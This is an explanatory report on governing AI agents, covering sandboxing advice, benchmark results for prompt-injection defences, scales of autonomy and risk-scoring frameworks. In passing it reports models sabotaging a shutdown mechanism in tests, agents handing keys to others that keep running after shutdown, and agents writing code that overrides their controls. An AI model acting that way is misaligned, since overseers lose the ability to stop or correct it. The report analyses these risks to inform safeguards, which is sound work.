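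OpenClaw began as a hobby project, and by late April 2026 a vulnerability database listed more than 400 security flaws in it, over 100 of them rated high and more than 10 critical. To limit what it can do, IMDA recommends using several agents with narrow roles instead of one with unrestricted access, and running each without administrator rights on a separate device or cloud system that holds no sensitive data. An ordinary software container may not be enough, because containers share parts of the underlying system and an attacker may be able to break out of one.

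IMDA also suggests keeping passwords and access keys away from the agent. The agent sends a request with a placeholder, and a separate service inserts the real key. The off switch, the logs and the rules on outgoing connections should also be kept where the agent cannot change them.

The OCBC and MSD cases are the organisations' own accounts, and IMDA drew its OpenClaw advice partly from agencies and companies that had experimented with the software. None of these sources provides outcome data, such as the number of incidents before and after introducing a limit. A deployer can use them as examples of workable designs, but cannot tell from them how much harm the limits prevented.

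### What limits cost in usefulness

Limits also block some legitimate work. If 5 of the retailer's 100 daily requests were for more than $100, an employee would spend about 25 minutes a day on them. That seems short compared with the more than eight hours the agent saves. Limits can block a larger share of the work when an agent's tasks are more varied. Researchers have measured this effect by comparing how many tasks agents complete with and without limits.

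Several of these studies use AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which some of the material the agent reads contains prompt injections. It records whether the agent completes its task and whether the attack succeeds. One of the better results comes from Progent, a system that enforces rules on an agent's use of tools. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. With Progent, the agent completed slightly fewer tasks when there was no attack (76.3%, down from 79.4%) and more when there was one (61.3%, up from 54.0%).

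Agents complete fewer tasks under stricter designs. *SkillGuard* (2026) tested a system that blocks whatever its permissions do not allow. Task success fell from 87.1% to 80.6% over 124 runs, a loss of about eight tasks. Among the coding agents, Claude Code and Gemini CLI showed no change, while Codex did slightly worse. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), strict limits lowered task success by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions. But the researchers saw no successful data theft, even when they assumed that an attacker fully controlled the model.

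The largest loss was in *SPA* (2026), which tested rules on where information may flow. These rules cut task success by almost half, from 53.0% to 29.0%, which few deployers would accept when successful attacks fell only from 0.4% to zero. The rest of the design had already stopped nearly all of the attacks.

Limits set in advance can make an agent fail tasks, partly because the rules are written before anyone knows exactly what the agent will encounter. *Sapien* (2026) tested a system that creates a policy for each task, and the agent failed at most 2 more tasks out of 20 under these policies. The policy often rested on a wrong assumption about the data or the workflow, and could also omit a tool the agent needed for reading. More detailed rules can help. A simple list of allowed tools must either permit email to anyone or forbid it completely, so the program writing the list often forbade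 it. With a more detailed rule, the retailer could let the refund agent email only the customer who placed the order.

A limit can improve an agent's results. In *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), blocking a prohibited action just before execution raised task success for a Claude Sonnet model. In one case, the block stopped the agent from forwarding information it shouldn't share but still let it create the lunch appointment it was meant to create. A similar block lowered task success for a Qwen model, although that comparison was exploratory.

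These studies used different models and tasks, so their figures don't show which system is best. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that researchers have no agreed criteria for evaluating least privilege, and recommends measuring wrongly blocked actions and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented. The retailer could start by running its 300 past refund requests through the new limits and counting how many honest customers the limits would have turned away.

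## Scales of autonomy and what each one counts

The retailer's caps restrict what the refund agent can do, however independently it works. Scales of autonomy instead grade how much an agent does without a person. Engineers have written such scales since the 1970s, and at least six now exist for AI agents. Several use the numbers 0 to 5, but a 4 can mean quite different things on different scales.

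### Scales for submersibles, cars and robots

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out ten levels for dividing decisions between a person and a computer. At level 1, the person does the whole job until handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 5, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 7, the computer acts and then reports what it did. At level 10, it decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

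In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automation into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function has its own level of automation. An air traffic system could be highly automated in tracking aircraft and predicting conflicts, while a controller still decides which plane should turn.

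The best-known scale is J3016, which the engineering association SAE International wrote for cars. At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver must stay engaged. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver must be ready to take over. SAE calls these conditions the "operational design domain", and they can include types of road, weather and times of day. At Level 4, the car needs no driver under those conditions. Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in removing the limits on where and when the car can drive itself.

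NIST led the work on Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), which grades a robot separately on the difficulty of its mission, the difficulty of its environment and its independence from humans. If one robot crossed rubble and another crossed the same distance of car park, both without help, they would get the same grade for independence, but the one on rubble would get a higher grade for environment.

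The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the US military abandon levels of autonomy. The board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, had reviewed many studies of such levels and found them "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process". Developers who worked towards a level concentrated on the computer and neglected how it would work with its operator. The board blamed this for brittle systems that needed extra staff. It also thought many developers had misread Sheridan's scale as a series of milestones, when he had meant it as a vocabulary for describing who was doing what at a given moment.

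The board's other main objection was that a system can be at several levels at once. It performs many functions, and the division of work between the system and people differs by function and may change during a flight. The board therefore proposed asking who uses the system, what phase the mission is in and what trade-offs each design choice involves.

Some of this criticism applies only to designing and buying military vehicles, where the board wanted more use of autonomy. A company deciding how closely to check an agent has a different purpose. But the point about several levels also applies to the refund agent, because it pays small refunds by itself and passes any request above $100 to an employee.

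### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade an agent by the role its user plays. They illustrate every level with the same model, tools and request. The user asks how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out, and the agent can browse the web, run code and write documents.

At level 1, the user is an operator, who plans the research and asks the agent for help, such as summarising a report. The agent may suggest an action but doesn't carry it out without approval. At level 2, the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and the two divide the work. The user might assign the reading to the agent, do the data analysis, and take over the reading if the agent starts inventing references.

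At level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, but asks the user for expertise and preferences along the way, such as which areas of the literature to explore further. The user can request changes but may be unable to take over directly. At level 4, the user is an approver, and the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. A level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the final report, while a level 4 agent would choose a format and ask the user to confirm it.

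At level 5, the user is an observer who can read a log of the agent's activity and press an emergency off switch but cannot otherwise intervene. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They think these agents could be justified when they work in a closed environment or the material is so complex that human involvement would worsen the result.

They also placed real products on the scale, using versions available in June 2025. Microsoft Copilot was at level 1, OpenAI's Operator at level 2, GitHub's Copilot agent at level 3 and the software engineering agent Devin at level 4. Current versions may belong at different levels.

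Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from an agent's capability. A developer can give a highly capable agent little autonomy by making it consult the user before every action, or let a weak agent work alone on a simple, well-defined task.

The separation is less clean at level 4, because the agent may have to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. Feng and colleagues accept that this may be difficult. An agent that is bad at it will skip some necessary approvals, so the user will have less control than intended. The deployer can reduce this problem by listing the actions that need approval and enforcing the list outside the model.

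### Autonomy and agency

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, though many writers use the terms interchangeably. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and an agent's tools can restrict that capacity. An agent that can use only a calculator has low agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has higher agency and lower autonomy. Agency in this sense is close to what IMDA calls action-space.

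Feng and colleagues define autonomy differently from IMDA because they count any person or AI system that makes the initial request as a user. A coding agent that regularly consults a supervising agent could therefore be at level 3 on their scale without any human involvement. IMDA's scale concerns human involvement, so the same coding agent would be at the top of it.

### Newer scales for AI agents

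IMDA adapted its four degrees of human involvement from Feng and colleagues' levels:

1. The agent proposes, and a person reviews and approves every action.
2. The agent and a person collaborate. The agent needs approval for significant steps, such as making a payment, and the person can intervene at any time.
3. The agent operates, and a person approves only critical steps or deals with failures. An example is a payment above a set amount.
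4. The agent operates, and a person observes. Nobody has to approve anything, though someone may audit the actions later.

The second degree combines the collaborator and consultant roles in Feng and colleagues' scale, since the person may either take over the work or pause it and request a change. The four degrees cover only part of what IMDA means by autonomy, which also depends on the agent's instructions. An agent that follows a fixed payroll procedure without human approval would be in the fourth degree, although it decides almost nothing.

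According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the Berkeley profile has six levels, from L0, where a human has direct control, to L5, where the user is an observer. L5 matches Feng and colleagues' top level, so the two scales probably grade much the same thing, with an extra level in the Berkeley profile for systems with no autonomy.

In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2026), Jim Reavis, chief executive of the industry association Cloud Security Alliance, presents a draft scale based on SAE's driving levels. A Level 0 system can only inform people. At Level 1 a person approves each action, and at Level 2 a person approves a whole plan, such as dozens of changes to a program. A Level 3 system decides for itself within boundaries. It might approve expenses up to $1,000 and refer larger ones to a person. A Level 4 system works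 across a broad scope while people watch for anomalies, and a Level 5 system can set its own goals. Reavis considers Level 5 unsuitable for businesses today.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, also adapted SAE's levels, but autonomy is only one of four properties in what they call an agentic profile. They grade each from 0 to 5:

- **Autonomy (A)** runs from complete dependence on a person to performing all tasks without oversight.
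- **Efficacy (E)** measures how far an agent can affect its environment, and how consequential that environment is.
- **Goal complexity (GC)** rises from a single goal pursued directly to many subgoals that the agent must balance and put in order. At the top, the agent can generate its own goals.
- **Generality (G)** is the breadth of tasks the agent can do, from one game to every human cognitive task.

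The efficacy grade combines three degrees of impact with three types of environment. In a simulated environment, nothing outside the simulation changes. In a mediated one, the agent affects the world through people, and in a physical one it acts on objects directly. Each step up in impact or environment adds one grade, so a small impact in a physical environment and a medium impact in a mediated one both get E.3. An agent that can only observe gets E.0.

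These categories fit software agents awkwardly. An agent that deletes a live database neither acts through a person nor handles physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the matrix as initial guidance and suggest that accounting for speed, scale or reversibility might improve it.

Lassiter and Bent use another profile, which treats autonomy as one of five dimensions of "agenticness". The others are interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (consistency across memory, context and intent).

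The table compares the factors each scale uses to assign grades. "Range of action" includes both the number of things a system can do and the conditions in which it can do them.

| Scale | Human involvement | Freedom to plan | Range of action | Task difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens | Yes, for each function | Partly | No | No |
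| SAE J3016 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly, through driving conditions |
| ALFUS | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| IMDA's four degrees | Yes | No | No | No |
| Berkeley profile | Yes | Probably | Probably not | Probably not |
| Reavis | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy only | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, full profile | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

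### One coding agent on every scale

Suppose customers of an online shop cannot pay, and its engineers ask a coding agent to fix the problem. The agent plans the work, edits the code, runs tests and releases the new code to the live website without asking anyone. It needs an engineer's approval only to change the customer database. When the work is finished, it reports what it did.

The shop also has a read-only version of the agent, with the same model and access to the same files. The engineers ask this version only to find the cause of the fault. It works without further contact and sends them a diagnosis.

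Placing the two versions takes some judgement, especially on the older scales, which nobody wrote for software agents.

| Scale | Repair agent | Read-only agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank (1 to 10) | 7, but 5 for database changes | 7 |
| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens | High for all four functions, but lower for choosing database changes | High for gathering and analysing information; engineers choose and carry out the repair |
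| SAE J3016 (0 to 5), by analogy | 4 | 4 |
| ALFUS | High independence, harder mission | High independence, easier mission |
| Feng and colleagues (1 to 5) | 4 | 5 |
| Berkeley profile (0 to 5) | Probably 4 | 5 |
| IMDA (four degrees) | Third | Fourth |
| Reavis (0 to 5) | 3 | 0 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (0 to 5 each) | A.3, E.3, GC.4, G.2 | A.4, E.2, GC.3, G.2 |

The repair agent is at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale but at Level 3 on Reavis's. The difference could matter because the Berkeley profile calls for enhanced oversight from L4 upwards, according to PPC Land. A company that applied Reavis's rating to the Berkeley profile would wrongly conclude that the agent didn't need enhanced oversight.

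The read-only agent gets the lowest grade on Reavis's scale because it cannot change anything and so only informs people. It gets the highest grade on Feng and colleagues' scale because it does everything the engineers asked without involving them, which makes them observers. Removing the agent's write access made it safer but raised its level on Feng and colleagues' scale, because engineers no longer had any database changes to approve.

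The grade also depends on how the assessor describes the task. If the engineers had asked the read-only agent to help them repair the fault, they would have had to write and release the fix themselves. They would then be operators or collaborators, and the agent would be at level 1 or 2 instead of 5.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assign A.3 to an agent that relies on a person for "critical determinations" and A.4 to one that works alone in certain circumstances. The approval rule for the database could fit either level, so people could disagree about the rating even when the agent is described precisely.

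### Counting the range of action twice

Deployers usually combine an autonomy grade with a judgement about impact. If the autonomy grade already includes the agent's range of action, that range is counted in both.

Suppose the retailer scores the refund agent's autonomy and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them to get a risk score. (The formula is only an illustration.) The agent starts with 3 for autonomy and 2 for impact, so its risk score is 6. The retailer then also lets it cancel orders and change delivery addresses, with the same human involvement, and its impact score rises to 4.

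- If the autonomy scale covers only human involvement, the risk score becomes 3 × 4 = 12.
- If the autonomy scale also includes range of action, autonomy might rise to 4, and the risk score becomes 4 × 4 = 16.

The retailer made only one change, but on the second scale it raised both numbers. More generally, if autonomy means independence multiplied by range, and impact means range multiplied by severity, then:

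risk = (independence × range) × (range × severity) = independence × severity × range²

Doubling the agent's range would then quadruple its risk score. A company seeking a lower score would also have too much reason to remove tools, which would reduce both numbers, and too little reason to add human approval, which would reduce only one. Multiplication also understates the risk of an agent graded zero. The read-only coding agent is at Level 0 on Reavis's scale, so its risk score would be zero whatever its impact, even if it can read customer records and copy them into its diagnosis.

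Scales based on SAE's levels are the most prone to double counting. On Reavis's scale, a Level 3 system has boundaries on its actions and a Level 4 system has a broad scope. Reavis suggests using these levels in the Cloud Security Alliance's existing risk score, which combines autonomy with how critical the system is, what it has permission to access and how far its impact could spread. An agent's permissions could then raise its score under both autonomy and access. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy grade rises as an agent performs more tasks by itself, which overlaps with their separate grade for generality. The problem also occurs outside SAE-based scales. Cihon and colleagues (2025) grade autonomy from an agent's code and include impact in that grade.

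The overlap causes less trouble for cars because they all do roughly the same job with the same few controls, and a serious mistake by any of them can kill someone. A driving level is therefore a fairly good guide to risk by itself. AI agents have much more varied jobs and tools, so two agents at the same level can do very different amounts of damage.

Range of action may also affect both likelihood and impact. An agent with more tools has more chances to choose the wrong one, and that mistake may do more damage. An assessor can reasonably consider both effects, just as IMDA lists external systems under both headings for different reasons. But the assessor should score them separately and explain each score, which is difficult when a grade for autonomy includes one of them without stating it.

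### A single level or a profile

The main advantage of a single level is that people can remember and use it. Reavis points out that regulators, manufacturers, insurers and consumers all understand SAE's levels, and he would like company boards to have a similar vocabulary for agents. *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, from interface, a think tank, calls grading by autonomy a useful first step towards legal categories and liability rules. Requirements are also easier to attach to a single level than to a collection of grades.

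A single autonomy level leaves out a lot, however. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the same autonomy grade, A.3, to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. A rule based on autonomy alone would therefore treat the two systems alike. But AlphaGo's efficacy is E.1 because it can affect only a game, while Claude's is E.3 because it can operate a computer. Claude also gets higher grades for goal complexity and generality.

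A difference of one level can also overstate a small difference in risk. Feng and colleagues consider a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself similar in risk to a level 4 agent that needs a person's approval to do so, if that approval is a simple click. Engin and Hand (2025) argue in *Toward Adaptive Categories* that fixed levels of autonomy, risk tiers and models of human oversight are increasingly insufficient on their own.

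A full profile keeps more information but is harder to turn into rules. Four properties with six grades each allow 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations, too many for a regulator to write requirements for each. Someone would have to group them, and would then face the same choices about what to leave out. The profile also takes longer to complete, and assessors can disagree on four grades instead of one.

Two grades, one for human involvement and one for range of action, are probably a good compromise for most deployers. They correspond to the two sides of IMDA's grid for the software engineering agent, and keeping them separate avoids the double counting. A deployer whose agents do very different kinds of work could add a third grade for task difficulty.

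It should also grade each type of action separately, since Reavis himself asks whether one system might need Level 3 for some actions and Level 1 for others. A single average for the refund agent would hide that it can pay refunds of up to $100 without anyone checking first.

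## Matching the depth of assessment to the level of autonomy

An autonomy grade changes nothing until a rule attaches a requirement to it. To write such a rule, a deployer has to choose which facts about an agent count, how to combine them, and what each result obliges it to do, such as run more tests or have a person approve payments. IMDA leaves these choices to the organisation. Companies and researchers have made them so differently that the refund agent can land in the lowest risk tier under one scheme and the highest under another. (A risk tier is a class of agents or actions that must meet the same set of requirements.)

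The level of autonomy can affect what to test as well as how much. Feng and colleagues suggest that developers of agents at levels 4 and 5 focus on long-term planning, because the user is no longer there to correct a bad plan. For agents at levels 2 and 3, they suggest examining how the agent decides when to ask the user for feedback. The refund agent settles most requests alone but passes some to an employee, so the retailer would want to test both its planning and how it decides when to involve an employee.

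### Dayos and MSD

Dayos scored each type of IT ticket for severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review. According to IMDA, the scores put every ticket type into one of three tiers:

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Propose a solution and carry it out once the user confirms, with no engineer involved |
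| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Corrections to links between systems, failed connections | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Releases to live systems, security changes | Nothing |

For Tier 1, the agent records how it classified each ticket and how confident it was, and a reviewer checks a sample biweekly.

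Dayos assessed the work first and then used the assessment to decide how much autonomy to allow. One agent therefore has three levels of autonomy, and nobody has to agree on a single grade for it.

The weak point is the claim that every Tier 1 action is reversible. An engineer can reset a password again, but if the agent gave the first one to an impostor, nobody can undo any copying of files before the next audit. Access requests (Tier 1) also sound similar to permission changes (Tier 3). The agent judges how complex each ticket is, so a sorting error might cause a ticket to miss an engineer's check. Dayos reports that it replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licences, but gives no error rates for any tier.

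MSD works in the other direction, using an agent's grade to decide how to review it. It bases its five levels of agency on factors such as an agent's permissions, its data and how closely people oversee it. Agents at the lower levels go through a light review, and those in the middle go through the company's standard AI impact assessment. Agents at higher levels go to the team that reviews the design of MSD's systems as a whole, and are tested where appropriate. For the highest levels, MSD also wants software that enforces its policies while an agent runs, and it is installing that software before it enables those levels.

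A company of MSD's size probably needs a quick review process for simple agents, or reviewers would have little time for the rest. But MSD's grade combines an agent's range of action and its human oversight into one measure. A reviewer who sees only a high grade can't tell whether the agent has too many permissions or too little supervision, and these problems need different remedies.

### The Berkeley profile and its critics

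The Berkeley profile's authors want governance to increase with an agent's autonomy. According to PPC Land, the enhanced oversight for agents at L4 and L5, the profile's top two levels, includes:

- emergency shutdown
- comprehensive logs of the agent's activity
- permissions that depend on the agent's assigned role

PPC Land lists no separate requirements for L0 to L3, and none that apply to L5 but not L4. By its account, most of the extra work comes when an agent moves from L3 to L4. The refund agent is probably at L4, because an employee has to handle only the larger requests, so it would need all three. Logs and role-based permissions take little effort to set up, so a deployer should probably use them at lower levels too.

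Other safeguards in the profile depend on the action rather than the agent's level of autonomy. Automated monitoring covers routine actions, people review anomalies and high-stakes decisions, and a senior committee handles the most critical issues.

In March 2026, Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* argued that the profile's controls are designed as if the problem they are supposed to solve did not exist. It makes three main criticisms.

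The first concerns the checkpoints at which the profile recommends human review, for example after a certain period without supervision or a certain number of calls to other software. An agent may have made its important decisions by then. If the retailer set a checkpoint at every 50th call, the refund agent could pay several fraudulent claims before anyone reviewed its work.

The second concerns shutdown. The profile cites tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100. An agent may also have passed work and access keys to other agents, which keep running after someone stops the original.

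Third, the profile relies on permissions fixed in advance, although it states that an agent's scope can grow or shrink as the agent works.

The article recommends its author's own rival catalogue of 48 controls, but it also calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework for managing agents' risks and agrees with treating agents as untrusted.

The best reply is that the profile contains more preventive controls than the criticism suggests. According to PPC Land, it calls for checks on an agent's plans before execution, human approval of external communications, secure delegation between agents, and safeguards against agents that try to avoid shutdown. It recommends strict sandboxing when people can't follow an agent's reasoning well enough. Fixed permissions can also restrain an agent whose plans change. For example, the refund tool rejects a $101 payment regardless of how the agent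 came to request it. The rival catalogue also relies on lists of allowed actions, which someone has to write in advance.

The point about shutdown is harder to answer because a recommendation to prevent agents from avoiding shutdown sets a goal without a method for reaching it. A deployer that stops one agent also still needs a way to find and stop the others.

### Averaging the risks

Some researchers replace levels with a calculated score. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, score each action an agent might take, either before deployment or while the agent is running. A language model identifies the relevant dimensions of risk, such as privacy or reversibility, and scores each one from 0 to 1 in each context that applies. A person can correct the scores. The formula then combines them:

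γ = Σ u(d) × [Σ p(c,d) × s(c,d)]

Here s(c,d) is the score for dimension d in context c. The inner sum is a weighted average of the scores across contexts, with weights p(c,d) that add up to 1. The outer sum adds these averages, each multiplied by the importance of its dimension, u(d). To put the result on a scale from 0 to 100, the developer divides γ by the sum of the importance weights and multiplies by 100.

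Under the sample thresholds, the agent may take an action that scores below 30. An action that scores from 30 up to 60 needs safeguards, and at 60 or above a person must decide. In the paper's example, a web agent is about to submit personal data to sign its user up for an account. The action scores 58, so the agent must first confirm the email address and verify the user's identity.

The main danger of an average is that several low scores can hide a high one. Suppose the refund agent is about to email a customer's home address to a stranger. Privacy scores 1.0, and four other dimensions of equal weight score 0.1 each:

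100 × (1.0 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 5 = 28

The agent could send the email without asking anyone. Satta Chiris and Mishra anticipate this problem, so they also measure how unevenly the risk is spread. This email would score 72 on their concentration scale of 0 to 100, and they recommend reviewing the outliers in such cases. But the sample thresholds use only the average, so a developer who copied them would need to add a separate rule, such as sending any action with a very high privacy score to a person for review.

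### Multiplying ranks

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a score for agents at financial institutions:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

The variable I is impact, from 1 to 10. A is autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). T is a score for the agent's tools. A read-only tool adds 0.5 if its data is internal and 1 if it is external. A tool that can change things adds 2.5 if the change is reversible and 5 if it isn't. T is capped at 20 so that an agent with dozens of harmless tools doesn't look dangerous.

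Agents that score 28.5 or more out of 38 go into the strictest tier, and those below 15.2 go into the lightest. (Narayanan and Nagaraj call the strictest tier Tier 1, which is Dayos's name for the lightest.) An agent in the strictest tier must pass tests for prompt injection and for extreme values in its tool calls. It must also supply at least 500 samples of its written reasoning as a baseline for later monitoring. An agent in the lightest tier needs only 50 samples and a check on the overall pattern of its outputs.

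The refund agent gets 4 for autonomy, because employees handle the exceptions and nobody reviews routine refunds. Its caps limit the damage, so the retailer might give it 4 for impact. The order lookup adds 0.5 to the tool score, and refunds and emails add 5 each:

R = 0.6 × (4 × 4) + 0.4 × 10.5 = 13.8

This puts the agent in the lightest tier, where it needs no test for prompt injection even though any customer can write to it. Reasonable people could easily disagree by one point on impact, and if the retailer chose 5 instead, the score would be 16.2 and the agent would move to the middle tier.

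Narayanan and Nagaraj claim to prove that adding tools alone can never raise an agent's tier, but their argument holds only for agents whose impact multiplied by autonomy is below 12. Adding eight read-only internal tools to the refund agent would raise its score from 13.8 to 15.4 and move it to a higher tier.

Multiplying impact by autonomy creates a larger problem, because very different agents can get the same score. An agent with impact 10 and autonomy 1 scores 10, as does one with impact 2 and autonomy 5. The first might prepare a bank's largest transfers for a person to approve, while the second might relabel files in an internal archive unsupervised.

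These numbers are ranks, so they don't measure how far apart the agents are. Suppose impact 2 means a loss of up to $1,000 and impact 10 a loss of up to $10 million. The archive agent would have to cause its worst loss 10,000 times as often as the bank agent for their expected losses to match. By giving them equal scores, the company assumes that five times as often is enough.

The company could also relabel its ten impact levels as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512. The levels would stay in the same order, but the bank agent's product would become 512 while the archive agent's would stay at 10. Multiplication made sense for the refund agent's expected loss because 100 requests, 1% and $40 are quantities, which can't be relabeled.

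On Narayanan and Nagaraj's scale, an agent should never score 10 for impact and 1 for autonomy, because their example of impact 10 is an agent that acts without human confirmation. Human oversight therefore affects both numbers, which is another case of double counting. The problem with ranks remains for other pairs, such as (8, 1) and (2, 4). Any agent with autonomy 1 also falls into the lightest tier, because it can score at most 14. A bank would therefore rely on the person who approves the transfers to catch problems the bank had not tested for.

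### Letting the worst dimension decide

In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), the assessor scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions but does not multiply the scores. This framework is separate from GovTech's, which has the same initials. Any score of 3, or level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, puts the agent in the high-risk tier. Otherwise, any score of 2 makes it medium risk. Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one.

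The retailer might score the refund agent like this:

| Dimension | What scores 3 | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No real-time oversight | 2: employees can step in |
| Decision scope | Decisions for the whole enterprise | 1: one request at a time |
| Temporal coupling | Continuous feedback loops | 1: requests are separate |
| Action authority | Full authority to execute transactions | 3: pays refunds, though with caps |
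| System reach | Outside or cross-domain systems | 2: several of the retailer's systems |
| Blast radius | Enterprise-wide or public-facing | 3: deals with the public |
| Persistence | Long-term memory | 2: remembers the current conversation |
| Reversibility | Irreversible or cascading actions | 2: some customers would return money |
| Control authority | Directs fleets of agents | 1: works alone |
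| Data sensitivity | Regulated or most valuable data | 2: names and purchases |
| Aggregation risk | Combines data across sessions | 1: does not combine data |
| Data egress | Several tools or external routes | 2: emails and payments, both restricted |

The agent is high risk because of its two 3s. Controls for that tier include outside validation, continuous monitoring and reporting to regulators, and the board may have to approve the agent. That is a lot of oversight for an agent that can pay out at most $6,000 a day. The retailer's caps also don't lower the agent's tier. Even with a limit of $5 per refund, the agent would stay in the top tier because it would still deal with the public.

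The two agents with equal products would both be high risk under this kind of rule, one for its impact and the other for its autonomy. The rule doesn't separate them either, but it errs on the side of caution. Relabelling the ranks doesn't change the result as long as the same agents count as high.

The framework also calculates an average, but it never changes the result. Liu and colleagues say the average helps to separate low risk from medium, yet an agent can average 1.5 or more only if it has at least one score of 2 or 3, which already rules out the low tier.

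Their examples show how much the risk rating depends on the scoring. A typical transaction agent is rated medium risk, below a decision-support system that only gives advice but reads regulated data. The transaction agent scores 1 for action authority, although the rubric gives 3 to an agent with full authority to execute transactions. If the retailer followed this example, it might rate its refund agent medium instead of high.

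Liu and colleagues accept that critics may find the rule too restrictive. Their example is software that listens to medical consultations, which Britain's National Health Service introduced despite its high-risk features and which they say has greatly improved efficiency. They reply that early warnings lead to better products in the long run by helping developers build safeguards, but they offer no data for this. A tier that contains most agents also doesn't help reviewers decide where to look first. Of the seven types of agent in the examples, four are rated high risk and none low, and even a tool that only suggests code is rated medium.

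The worst dimension might be better used to choose which checks an agent needs. If the agent scored a 3 for action authority, the retailer would have to test the payment caps, and if it scored a 3 for blast radius, the retailer would have to roll it out gradually. Because the agent reads customers' messages, it would need prompt-injection tests whatever its total score. The retailer could reserve board approval for agents that could do much more damage.

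### Evidence for the scores

None of the three papers compares its scores with what agents later did. Satta Chiris and Mishra describe one sample case and say their method reduces unintended sign-ups and data leaks, but report no counts. Liu and colleagues scored typical agents of each type instead of specific systems and acknowledge that two users may interpret the rubric differently.

Narayanan and Nagaraj ran a simulation with 17 invented agents. They made one agent fail and confirmed that their system blocked the six that depended on it, directly or indirectly, while the other ten kept working. They also tested a monitor for changes in agents' reasoning, using artificial data. These results support the parts of the system that contain failures and detect changes. They don't show whether an agent that scores 30 is more dangerous than one that scores 15, because the researchers chose the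 impact and autonomy scores themselves.

Researchers could test the tiers by scoring many agents before deployment, recording their incidents and losses for several months, and checking whether agents in higher tiers did worse. Agents in higher tiers have stronger safeguards, which could hide a real difference in risk, so researchers would need to compare agents with similar safeguards. Organisations would also have to describe their agents in the same way. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) reports that even finance, where risk management is fairly mature, has no shared framework for describing or validating agent reliability.

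Until someone runs such a test, a deployer can use these scores to make its reasoning visible and consistent, but a low score isn't evidence that an agent is safe.

### Whether to bar full autonomy

The strictest requirement a tier can carry is a ban. Dayos bars its agent from Tier 3 actions, but will reconsider some of them as safeguards improve. The Berkeley profile and TrustX ARC allow agents at the top level of autonomy if they have enough controls. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody should build such agents.

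Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. They reviewed research, products, industry surveys and news reports, and compared the benefits and risks at five levels of control. Some benefits grow with autonomy, since the agent can help with more while needing less guidance. But errors also have more chances to compound, and an attacker who hijacks the agent can do more with it. At the top level, the agent could write and run code that overrides the controls people use to stop it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore prefer agents that leave some control with people.

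This account of how risk grows is plausible, but it includes no measurements of how often agents at each level cause harm. The argument is strongest for the highest level of autonomy, because an agent that can remove its own controls makes every other safeguard less reliable.

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, but they define a fully autonomous system differently, as one that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. They worry mainly that such a system could replace the goal people gave it with one that threatens humanity. They do not oppose autonomy under human oversight, but they reject any date after which full autonomy would become acceptable, because they think some of their arguments will always apply.

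Feng and colleagues are also wary of level 5 agents, since small errors can compound when no user intervenes. But they would not rule out developing such agents carefully in a closed environment, such as a simulation, or using them for work where developers can show that human involvement makes the result worse.

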